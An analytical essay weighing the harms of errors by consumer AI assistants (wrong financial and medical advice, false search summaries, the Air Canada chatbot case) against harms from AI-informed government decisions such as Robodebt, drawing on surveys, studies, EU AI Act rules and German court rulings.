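# Harm from unreliable AI assistants compared with harm from AI-informed decisions by governments and consultancies

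## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems make mistakes when members of the public ask them for help and when governments and their consultancies use them. Many people think the mistakes in government matter more, and they tend to have cases like these two in mind.

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, the wrong rule for claiming a reduced bereavement fare. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

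Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a welfare scheme that averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and treated a gap between that average and their reported earnings as an overpayment. Hundreds of thousands of people received debt notices, and many of them owed nothing.

The usual argument is that anyone worried about unreliable AI should worry about government first, because a chatbot's mistake is a nuisance while a mistake inside a public body can wreck lives. That may be right, but the contrast combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

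### The premises

The argument has no canonical text, so any full statement of it is a reconstruction. It seems to need five premises.

1. Errors by AI assistants (chatbots, AI search summaries and AI agents that members of the public use for answers or errands) mostly cost each user little money.
2. Users can check, ignore or contest what an assistant tells them.
3. An institutional error, meaning a mistake that a public body adopts and applies to people with its authority, hits many people at once and has legal force, and those people cannot leave.
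4. AI errors now reach official decisions, either directly or through consultants.
5. The harms we can count are a fair guide to the harms we cannot.

Conclusion: institutional errors that come from AI do more harm than the errors of AI assistants.

Premise 4 covers two different routes. In the first, a public body runs an automated decision system, which is software that makes or triggers official decisions about people using fixed rules or a learned model. In the second, officials make an AI-informed decision, which means they decide themselves but rely on AI output that they got directly from a chatbot or read in someone's report.

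Premise 1 is only about money. A chatbot's answer can also injure the person who follows it or damage the reputation of someone who never used the chatbot, and the usual form of the argument leaves those harms out.

The word "more" in the conclusion could refer to harm per person or to total harm. Harm is diffuse when many people each lose a little, and concentrated when a smaller number each lose a lot. A million people who lose $10 each lose as much in total as a thousand people who lose $10,000 each. Comparing one airline passenger with one welfare recipient therefore shows something only about harm per person. The claim that institutional errors do more harm altogether is much bigger than the claim that they do more harm to each person they reach, and supporting it requires the number of people affected as well as the size of their losses.

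Both versions also depend on what caused what. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system or without its error. If a clerk working by hand would have sent the same wrong letter, the software added no harm. Attribution means showing that a particular system or error caused a particular harm. Moffatt could do this easily because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's message. A person who puts off seeing a doctor after reading an AI search summary probably has no screenshot and may never connect the two events. The argument therefore relies heavily on premise 5, which allows the recorded cases to stand in for the unrecorded ones.

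Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that governments should regulate institutional errors more tightly than AI assistants. That claim also requires reasons to think that rules would prevent the errors at an acceptable cost, and that existing law does not already deal with them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, also sorts the harms first and treats whether regulation is the right tool at all as a separate question.

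### Fixed rules, predictive models and chatbots

The cases that people cite in this debate involve three kinds of software, and they go wrong in different ways.

In a fixed-rule system, such as Robodebt, people write the rule and a computer applies it. If the rule is wrong, the result is wrong in the same way for everyone the rule covers.

A predictive model learns from past records to estimate something about a person, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend or the number of days a patient will need in hospital. Estimates that are about right for a group can be badly wrong for one of its members. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine three defendants of the same age, with the same number of past offences and of relatives with criminal histories. A model that uses only those facts must give all three the same score, even though one is deeply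 remorseful, another was arrested by mistake, and the third intends to complete the crime.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which generates text. Its characteristic error is the hallucination, which is false content that an AI system presents as fact, such as an invented source or event.

Lawyers do not count all of this as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows "fixed human-programmed rules" from the EU's legal definition, along with some very simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge do count. The guidelines are not binding, but under them a program that averages someone's income and subtracts one number from another would probably not be AI. The best-known benefit scandal is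 therefore good evidence for premise 3, about what happens when a public body applies a mistake at scale, but at best indirect evidence for premise 4, which is about AI.

Hallucination is the error that can appear in both a customer's chat and a minister's briefing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text, so that it gives high probability to strings resembling that text. Kalai and colleagues relate this to a simpler task, which is to look at a candidate statement and classify it as valid or as an error. Any language model can double as such a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Whatever makes the yes-or-no task hard must therefore make generation hard as well, and the authors prove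 a bound that comes to roughly

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate.

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. The bound is highest for facts that follow no pattern, like birthdays, because the rest of the data doesn't help distinguish true dates from false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts, even if the data contain no errors.

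Later training should remove these errors but only partly does. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, most of which award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to score well will guess. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

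*Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account from OpenAI, where most of the authors worked, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, so hallucination is not inevitable. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, still finds it in state-of-the-art models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on one narrow task, naming software packages, and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they named did not exist. The rate for the best model of 2024 was also 3.6 percent.

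Stronger models have come out since then, and a rate for package names should not be applied to fare rules or legal citations. Still, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4 percent on a new Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time.

This mechanism does not depend on who is asking. A benefits officer and an airline customer who ask the same model the same question are equally likely to get a false answer, so any difference in harm must come from what happens afterwards.

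### Who holds something like it

Narayanan and Kapoor make part of this argument. They mainly contrast predictive AI with generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. They call generative AI immature, unreliable and prone to misuse, but are "cautiously optimistic" about it in the long run. They think predictive AI often does not work at all, and cite evidence that the tools courts use to judge whether a defendant is risky do only slightly better than random guessing.

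Narayanan warned in Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023) that such tools can "foreclose people's life chances". In a later interview, Princeton University's *AI Snake Oil*, he said that predictive AI has "by far" the most impact on people's lives of any kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's book comes very close to premise 3. They write that people who object to AI in hiring can avoid the employers that use it, but when governments use predictive AI, "individuals have no choice but to comply."

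That supports the argument above less than it seems to, because they compare technologies and the argument compares settings. They also qualify their remark about hiring, since an applicant has nowhere else to go if many employers buy the same software. Many of their worst examples come from business. An insurance assessment predicted that an 85-year-old woman would recover in 17 days, and her payments stopped on schedule although she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. The insurer Allstate planned to set its Maryland rates with a model that would have steeply raised prices for a list of customers on which people over 62 were heavily overrepresented. Maryland rejected the plan, but the company uses the tool in at least ten other states.

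The contrast these texts draw between predictive and generative AI also does not rank the harm from an official who relies on a chatbot, which is generative AI inside a government, or from a fixed-rule debt system, which is neither. The texts support the view that, as of about 2024, predictions used by powerful organisations were doing more damage than generated text. They argue for this view from cases and from the limits of prediction, but do not tally the harms on each side.

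Other writers accept other parts of the argument. Katyal warns in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*UCLA Law Review*, 2019) that for poorer people "an algorithm's mistake can be ruinous", because it can cost them a job, a home, credit, insurance or schooling. This is the concentrated harm of premise 3, but Katyal thinks far too much of the injustice happens "at the hands of private industry" and looks to industry for much of the remedy. Curl and Rozenshtein put misinformation and biased automated decisions in separate categories but do not rank the categories by total harm. They write that automated systems now make some of "the most consequential decisions in people's lives".

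In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht replies that Narayanan and Kapoor hold predictive software to the wrong standard. He writes that more than 260,000 people sought asylum in Canada in 2023, and that claimants wait about four years for the government's decision. He thinks software could decide claims faster and more accurately, even if it made mistakes. That would need to be tested, and speed is no benefit when a claim is wrongly refused. But he is right that an error in a government decision counts against AI only to the extent that people would have done better. The same applies to errors by chatbots, whose users might otherwise have asked a badly informed friend.

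### How the EU's AI Act ranks the risks

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, is the closest thing to an official ranking. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, which carry heavy duties. The third covers systems with disclosure duties, and everything else is minimal-risk. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

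Official decisions are near the top of the Act's risk tiers. *Annex III*, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It also includes tools that help police assess evidence, officials examine asylum claims, or judges research and apply the law. *Recital 58* gives a reason similar to premise 3, that people who apply for public benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. An ordinary customer-service chatbot has to meet only the disclosure rule. Under such a rule, Air Canada would have had to tell Moffatt what was answering, which it had not explained, but the fare advice would have been just as wrong.

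A system's risk class depends on its use, so the same technology can fall into several classes. In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim to care benefits is high-risk. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the case handler reviews them. A chatbot that helps people fill in a loan application is outside the high-risk class.

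The ranking is imperfect support for the argument. *Annex III* puts hiring software, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance in the same class as welfare and policing, so it separates decisions about people from answers given to people, not government from business. It has no entry for a chatbot that helps a consultant write a policy report, which is one of the two routes in premise 4. Lawmakers also based the classes on what they feared in advance, not on a count of harms.

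The heavier duties are also not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for *Annex III* systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The *Annex III* rules, which cover welfare, asylum and policing systems, were postponed by 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies would need were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. The lighter duty to disclose AI interactions, which applies to chatbots, was not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

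Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks even the amended Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". A reader could accept all five premises and still agree with her, because her complaint is about the burden the rules impose, not where AI does the most harm.

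## Money lost through wrong answers from AI assistants

Premises 1 and 2 hold that an assistant's mistakes cost each user little money, and that users can catch or contest them. A count of wrong answers can't settle either, because a wrong answer costs nothing until someone acts on it. The total loss over a year is roughly

questions asked × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers acted on × average loss per action.

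Most of the figures in the news are error rates, which alone are a poor measure of harm. An assistant that gets 10 percent of questions about capital cities wrong costs its users nothing, while one that gets 1 percent of questions about pension transfers wrong could cost them a great deal.

Multiplying averages can also give a wrong estimate, because the terms affect each other. Someone investing an inheritance probably checks an answer more carefully than someone settling a bet. The estimate also leaves out the money some people save by acting on right answers, so the net effect of assistants on their users' finances could be positive even if the losses are large.

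### How often the answers are wrong

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. It published the results that November. Its experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether the answer gave suitable warnings. Meta AI scored 55 out of 100, ChatGPT 64, Microsoft Copilot 68, Google Gemini 69, Google AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above search results) 70, and Perplexity 71.

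An accurate answer could lose marks for being muddled or for failing to suggest a solicitor, so a score of 64 does not mean that 36 percent of the answers were wrong. The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores, because one can ask how much money each would have cost.

The best-known example involves the ISA, a British savings account that shelters up to £20,000 a year from tax. Testers asked how to invest their "£25k annual ISA allowance". ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and that two of them suggested what to do with the £5,000 above the limit. A saver who followed the bad advice would more likely have lost some tax relief on that £5,000 than the £5,000 itself.

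Other mistakes could have cost more. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who does a bad job, which can put the customer in breach of contract. Asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government service alongside companies that charge high fees. All the tools suggested that airlines owe compensation for a delay only if they are at fault. But an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still owe money if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. A passenger who believed the tools would not claim, and would never find out that they might have been owed money.

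The models have changed since then. In a 2026 test, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Gemini scored 68 percent, Copilot 66, AI Overviews 63, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 60 each. ChatGPT named a product that does not exist when asked for the best savings rates. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

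The two tests don't show that the tools had got worse, because the second covered only money and had far fewer questions. Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, probably more because of the size of the tests than because of any change in Perplexity. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own testing with web search switched on. Both objections are fair, although a user who asks one question with the default settings gets whatever answer those settings produce. The newer test does show that free assistants were still making factual errors about money in 2026, some of them elementary.

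### Sixteen thousand wrong summaries a second

A much larger number has circulated for Google's AI summaries, which are said to give 500 billion wrong answers a year, or about 16,000 a second. That number applies an error rate of about one in ten to five trillion searches a year. The error rate comes from a New York Times report, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, which also said that Google handles more than five trillion searches a year.

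The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every search produces a summary, and many don't. In the first Which? test, only 28 of the 40 questions produced one. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 7,000 a second. An error rate of 9 percent, with summaries on half of all searches, gives the same figure.

The error rate comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that did the analysis for the Times. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the summary and collected its cited passages. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the summary had the right answer, and Oumi's own model judged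 whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of the judgements.

In early 2026, when Google was using its Gemini 3 model, 91 percent of the 1,609 summaries that Oumi could assess gave the right answer. A Google spokesperson replied that SimpleQA does not resemble what people really search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. The wrong official answers are the lesser problem, since Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a fact-checked version that Google made. OpenAI wrote the questions to be difficult, so the error rate on everyday searches could well be lower. However, Oumi marked only the answer to the question asked, so a summary could contain other false statements and still count as correct.

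Google has also updated the model since Oumi's tests, launching Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the study did not test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many of the errors the summaries added.

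Even an exact error rate would not show how much money people lost. At the lower estimate of 225 billion wrong summaries a year, if one in a million led somebody to lose $10, the total loss would be $2.25 million, which is trivial for a service of that size. If one in a thousand did, the total would be $2.25 billion. Oumi's study is compatible with either total because it has no data on what people did after seeing the summaries.

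### What users say they lost

Surveys can give a rough idea of how often acting on a chatbot's advice hurts people's finances. El Issa's *Data* reports a survey of 2,003 American adults that the Harris Poll ran for the personal finance website NerdWallet on 23 and 24 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 26 percent had asked a chatbot a personal finance question, and 27 percent of that group had acted on the advice. Among those who had acted on it, 29 percent said that doing so had hurt their finances the most recent time, 39 percent said it had helped, and 32 percent said it had made no difference.

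Multiplying the shares gives

0.26 × 0.27 × 0.29 ≈ 0.02,

so about 2 percent of American adults, or some 5 million people, would say that a chatbot's advice had hurt them financially. The same sum for those it helped gives 2.7 percent, or about 7 million.

The estimate of five million people rests on a small sample. Of the 496 chatbot users in the sample, about 134 had acted on the advice, and about 39 of those said it had hurt them. Sampling error alone puts the true share hurt among people who acted on the advice between about 21 and 37 percent, or roughly 4 to 7 million people. Only about 13 more respondents said the advice had helped them than said it had hurt them, which is too small a difference to be confident that it is real.

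There are other reasons to be careful with the survey result. People judged for themselves whether they were worse off, so they could blame sound advice when a sensible fund fell with the market, or credit advice that left them overpaying tax without knowing it. Harris asked only about the latest occasion, so it missed people whose earlier attempts had gone wrong. NerdWallet, which paid for the survey, competes with chatbots for readers, since it publishes financial guidance and earns money from the companies whose products it features.

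The most serious gap for premise 1 is that the published results don't include how much money people lost, so "hurt" could mean a $15 bank charge or a lost deposit on a house.

The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) summarises another survey, by Pearl.com, an AI platform for professional services, in which 19 percent of people reported losing $100 or more by following an AI's financial advice. The figure was 27 percent among Generation Z. If the 19 percent held for all American adults, that would be about 50 million people, almost ten times the number that the Harris survey implies.

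That is hard to believe, partly because the same poll found that only 20 percent of people had acted on AI financial advice. If both figures are shares of everyone surveyed, 95 percent of those who acted lost at least $100. If the 19 percent is a share of only those who acted, it equals about 4 percent of everyone surveyed, which is much closer to the Harris result. The second reading seems more plausible, but the summary does not confirm it.

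A Pearl spokesperson said that respondents decided for themselves what counted as "bad advice", and the poll did not ask how they had lost the money. About a fifth said they were buying cryptocurrencies on an AI's suggestion. Anyone who did so before prices fell would have lost money, even if the AI had said nothing false. Pearl also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it offers an alternative to ordinary chatbots.

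These surveys make it hard to dismiss the losses as imaginary. But they don't support premise 1, that the typical loss is small, because neither reports an average and a $100 threshold puts no upper limit on the losses counted.

### A lifetime of following the advice

Respondents in both surveys looked back on a single decision, but the effects of financial advice often take longer to appear. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice every year of their adult lives.

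The researchers first asked about 1,000 American adults to write messages to a chatbot. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest their savings. The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people, who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live until 90. They repeated the following steps for each simulated person in each year.

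1. The software drew a message at random from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with those of the simulated person.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words.
3. Another model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and put into each kind of investment.
4. The software drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, from distributions based on American data, and moved on to the next year.

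In one example, the advice to a 22-year-old who earned $29,480 amounted to spending $22,847 and saving $6,633, with $1,000 of the savings in safe assets and the rest in a diversified stock fund.

By the standard economic theory of lifetime saving, the advice was better than most people's habits. A third of the respondents owned no shares, whereas more than 99 percent of the simulated people held some. In every age group, over a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone who followed the advice had substantial savings by age 30. The simulated savers retired with more than $1 million on average.

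GPT-5.2's advice had flaws. It relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, and it recommended that people who had lost their jobs cut their spending by about half even when they had plenty saved. It also recommended that retired people spend too little. Replacing the respondents' messages with a carefully written one that set out all the relevant facts improved the spending advice. The main analysis gave similar results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

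The comparison with real habits is limited because the simulated people always follow the advice and cannot borrow, so none of them has credit card debt. Real people with less than $10,000 may already know that they should save more. Choukhmane and colleagues leave the question of whether the advice would change what people do to later work. The method would also miss many of the errors that Which? found, because it extracts only the amounts to spend and invest. An answer that gave the wrong tax limit would score the same as one that gave the right limit if both recommended saving $6,000. An assistant can therefore give good broad financial advice and still get individual facts wrong.

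The results on differences between users bear most directly on premise 1. The researchers repeated the simulation using messages from only one group at a time, with the same pay and market returns for each group. The table gives the difference in average wealth at age 60.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Compared with | Wealth at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy | People with high financial literacy | $45,878 lower |
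| Women | Men | $59,890 lower |
| People who had never used AI for financial advice | People who had | $99,797 lower |

These gaps amount to about 4 to 6 percent of wealth. The first two arose mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended a slightly smaller share of stocks, by 2.35 percentage points for people with low financial literacy and 3.48 for women. The third arose mainly because the advice led to less saving. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stocks between men and women came from differences in what they wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that had not mentioned gender, so the model answered otherwise identical questions differently.

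Both groups in every row of the table follow the chatbot's advice, so the $60,000 gap between men and women doesn't show that the advice costs a woman money. She may still be much better off than if she had carried on as before. The gap is a loss only if the men got better advice, and that isn't obvious, because a portfolio with fewer stocks grows more slowly on average but also carries less risk. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that the model might be making reasonable inferences about how men's and women's circumstances differ, or might be repeating biases from its training data.

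If some of the gap is unjustified, however, it is a large sum for one person to lose, and she would almost certainly never discover it. No answer would contain a false statement. She would have received a slightly more cautious recommendation each year for 38 years and would never have seen the recommendations other users received. A good or bad decade in the stock market could easily hide a 4 percent difference. So premise 1 may be wrong about some users, and surveys like the Harris and Pearl ones could not detect this because those users would never report a loss.

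### Whether users check

Users can ignore an assistant's advice, unlike a debt notice. In the Harris survey, nearly three-quarters of those who had asked a chatbot about money had not acted on the advice.

The people who did act were less careful. El Issa reports that 20 percent of them acted immediately, 36 percent first asked the chatbot follow-up questions, 29 percent did more research online, 9 percent talked to a financial adviser and 5 percent talked to someone else they trusted. The answers add up to 99 percent, so they probably don't overlap, which would mean that more than half consulted only the chatbot. About half of all Americans surveyed were not confident that they could judge whether such advice was accurate.

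Links to sources are meant to make answers easy to check, and OpenAI and Microsoft both mentioned them in their replies to Which?, but they help only if the linked page supports the answer. In Oumi's test, 57 percent of the Google summaries that gave the right answer also contained at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. Oumi could not see all the material that Google's model had used, so some of those claims may have had a good source. But a user who clicks the link can't see that source either, and is left unsure whether the answer is correct.

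### Contesting an answer afterwards

Someone who has lost money needs a person or company to claim it from. For Moffatt, that was clearly Air Canada, which ran the chatbot, sold the ticket and set the fare rules. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, Moffatt asked for C$880, the difference between the regular and bereavement fares. Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had said. It had offered a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, according to the ruling, which Global News quotes.

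The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees, in February 2024, 15 months after the booking.

Moffatt's case supports premise 2 in one way, since an ordinary customer contested a chatbot's answer and won without going to a full court. But to win, Moffatt had to discover the mistake, have a record of it, put an exact figure on the loss and pursue a few hundred dollars for more than a year. Most people would probably let a loss of that size go.

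A user who gets the same wrong answer from a general-purpose assistant is in a weaker position, because the airline didn't give the advice and the AI company didn't sell the ticket. In Britain, the Mills Review, commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority, discussed whether consumers could get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate financial advice. Which? notes in its report on the newer test that this "isn't yet the case".

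German courts have started to consider whether an assistant's operator is liable for what the assistant produces. The most widely reported ruling is the Munich regional court's judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026). Two related publishing companies had found that a Google search for their name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI summary that began by confirming the suspicion. The summary described them as luring customers into subscriptions and linked them to businesses they had nothing to do with, a link that appeared in none of the pages it cited.

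The harm in that case was to the companies' reputation, but the court's reasoning applies to anyone who relies on a summary. Google argued that sensible users know AI answers can be wrong and can check them against the links. The court accepted that users could check, but held that a publisher is still responsible for a statement that readers could disprove with more research. Users had no particular reason to look further, because the summary made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link anyway.

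The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement, not as a search result. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that under German law a company is directly liable for its own statements, whereas an ordinary search engine is liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

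So far the court has issued only an interim injunction, which stops the false statements but pays nothing to people who believed them. It also took companies with lawyers to get it. The companies complained to Google on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address and sent them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

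The ruling may be overturned. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. German courts also agree less than Vetrugno suggests in describing several of them as "arriving at the same place". On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin declined to treat AI summaries as the search operator's own statements, reasoning that users understand them as digests of other people's pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the two decisions. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the rulings do not directly contradict each other, but they rest on opposite views of how readers understand a summary. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may decide the question, since a higher regional court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related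 case.

### Agents that buy things

The Which? tests and the surveys concern people who read an answer and then decided what to do. They are a poor guide to losses from AI agents that buy things on a user's behalf, because an agent can act without the user making that decision. The share of wrong answers acted on could therefore rise from a small fraction to nearly all of them.

In answer to a question about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity put links to expensive refund companies next to the free government service. A reader could ignore those links, but an agent told to "claim my tax refund" might sign up with one of the companies and pay its fee. The user would then have to notice the charge and try to reverse it, which is harder than not clicking a link. Developers can make the agent ask before it pays, although people who have to approve every purchase may soon stop reading what they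 approve.

However, AI agents could make losses easier to prove, because a purchase leaves a record of the date, amount and seller. A passenger who never claimed compensation because of a chatbot's wrong answer has no record of the loss.

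## Injury, death and damaged reputation from AI assistants

People ask chatbots about chest pains, medicines and suicidal thoughts as well as savings accounts. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. A wrong answer could do harm that money can't repair. The biggest weakness of premise 1 is that it leaves out such harm.

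### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

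The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 British adults and asked what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

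When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of cases.

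Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations. But they suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were bad at choosing among them. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

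The trial only partly supports the objection to premise 1. People without a chatbot were just as likely to choose the wrong course of action, so the chatbots did no measurable harm on the decision that matters most for safety. They didn't help either, and their users were less likely to think of the most serious conditions. The participants were also imagining an illness rather than experiencing one, and they were using models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether their users would do any better.

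### Tests on emergencies in 2026

Several groups tested newer systems in 2026, but without members of the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched that January. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. In 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies (52 percent), the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department immediately.

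That figure comes from only four case descriptions of two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. It seems to have recognised emergencies with classic symptoms and missed ones that were still developing.

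The rate also depends on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models underrated the urgency of the emergencies in 17 percent of answers with the original wording, and in 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely.

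But all of those free answers recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as not urgent enough. A doctor who reviewed 23 free answers from across the test, many of them chosen because they were hard to score, rated 20 as clinically safe. So some of the reported failures come from forcing a paragraph of advice into one of four categories. Still, getting care later that day instead of immediately could matter for a person whose asthma is getting worse.

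A more recent test found lower error rates, although it used different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing problems. Respiratory doctors marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. Stronger models have come out since, and emergencies make up a much smaller share of real users' questions, but 8 percent is still a high rate for an error that can kill someone.

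Users would also have trouble telling which answers are bad. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a test in which each chatbot also had to state its confidence. In all 23 cases where a chatbot underrated an emergency, it stated high confidence. That is a problem for premise 2, because a confident answer gives a frightened person no particular reason to check it.

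### Injuries and benefits

These tests measure the quality of advice. Cases where bad advice can be connected to an injury are much rarer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not be sure what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

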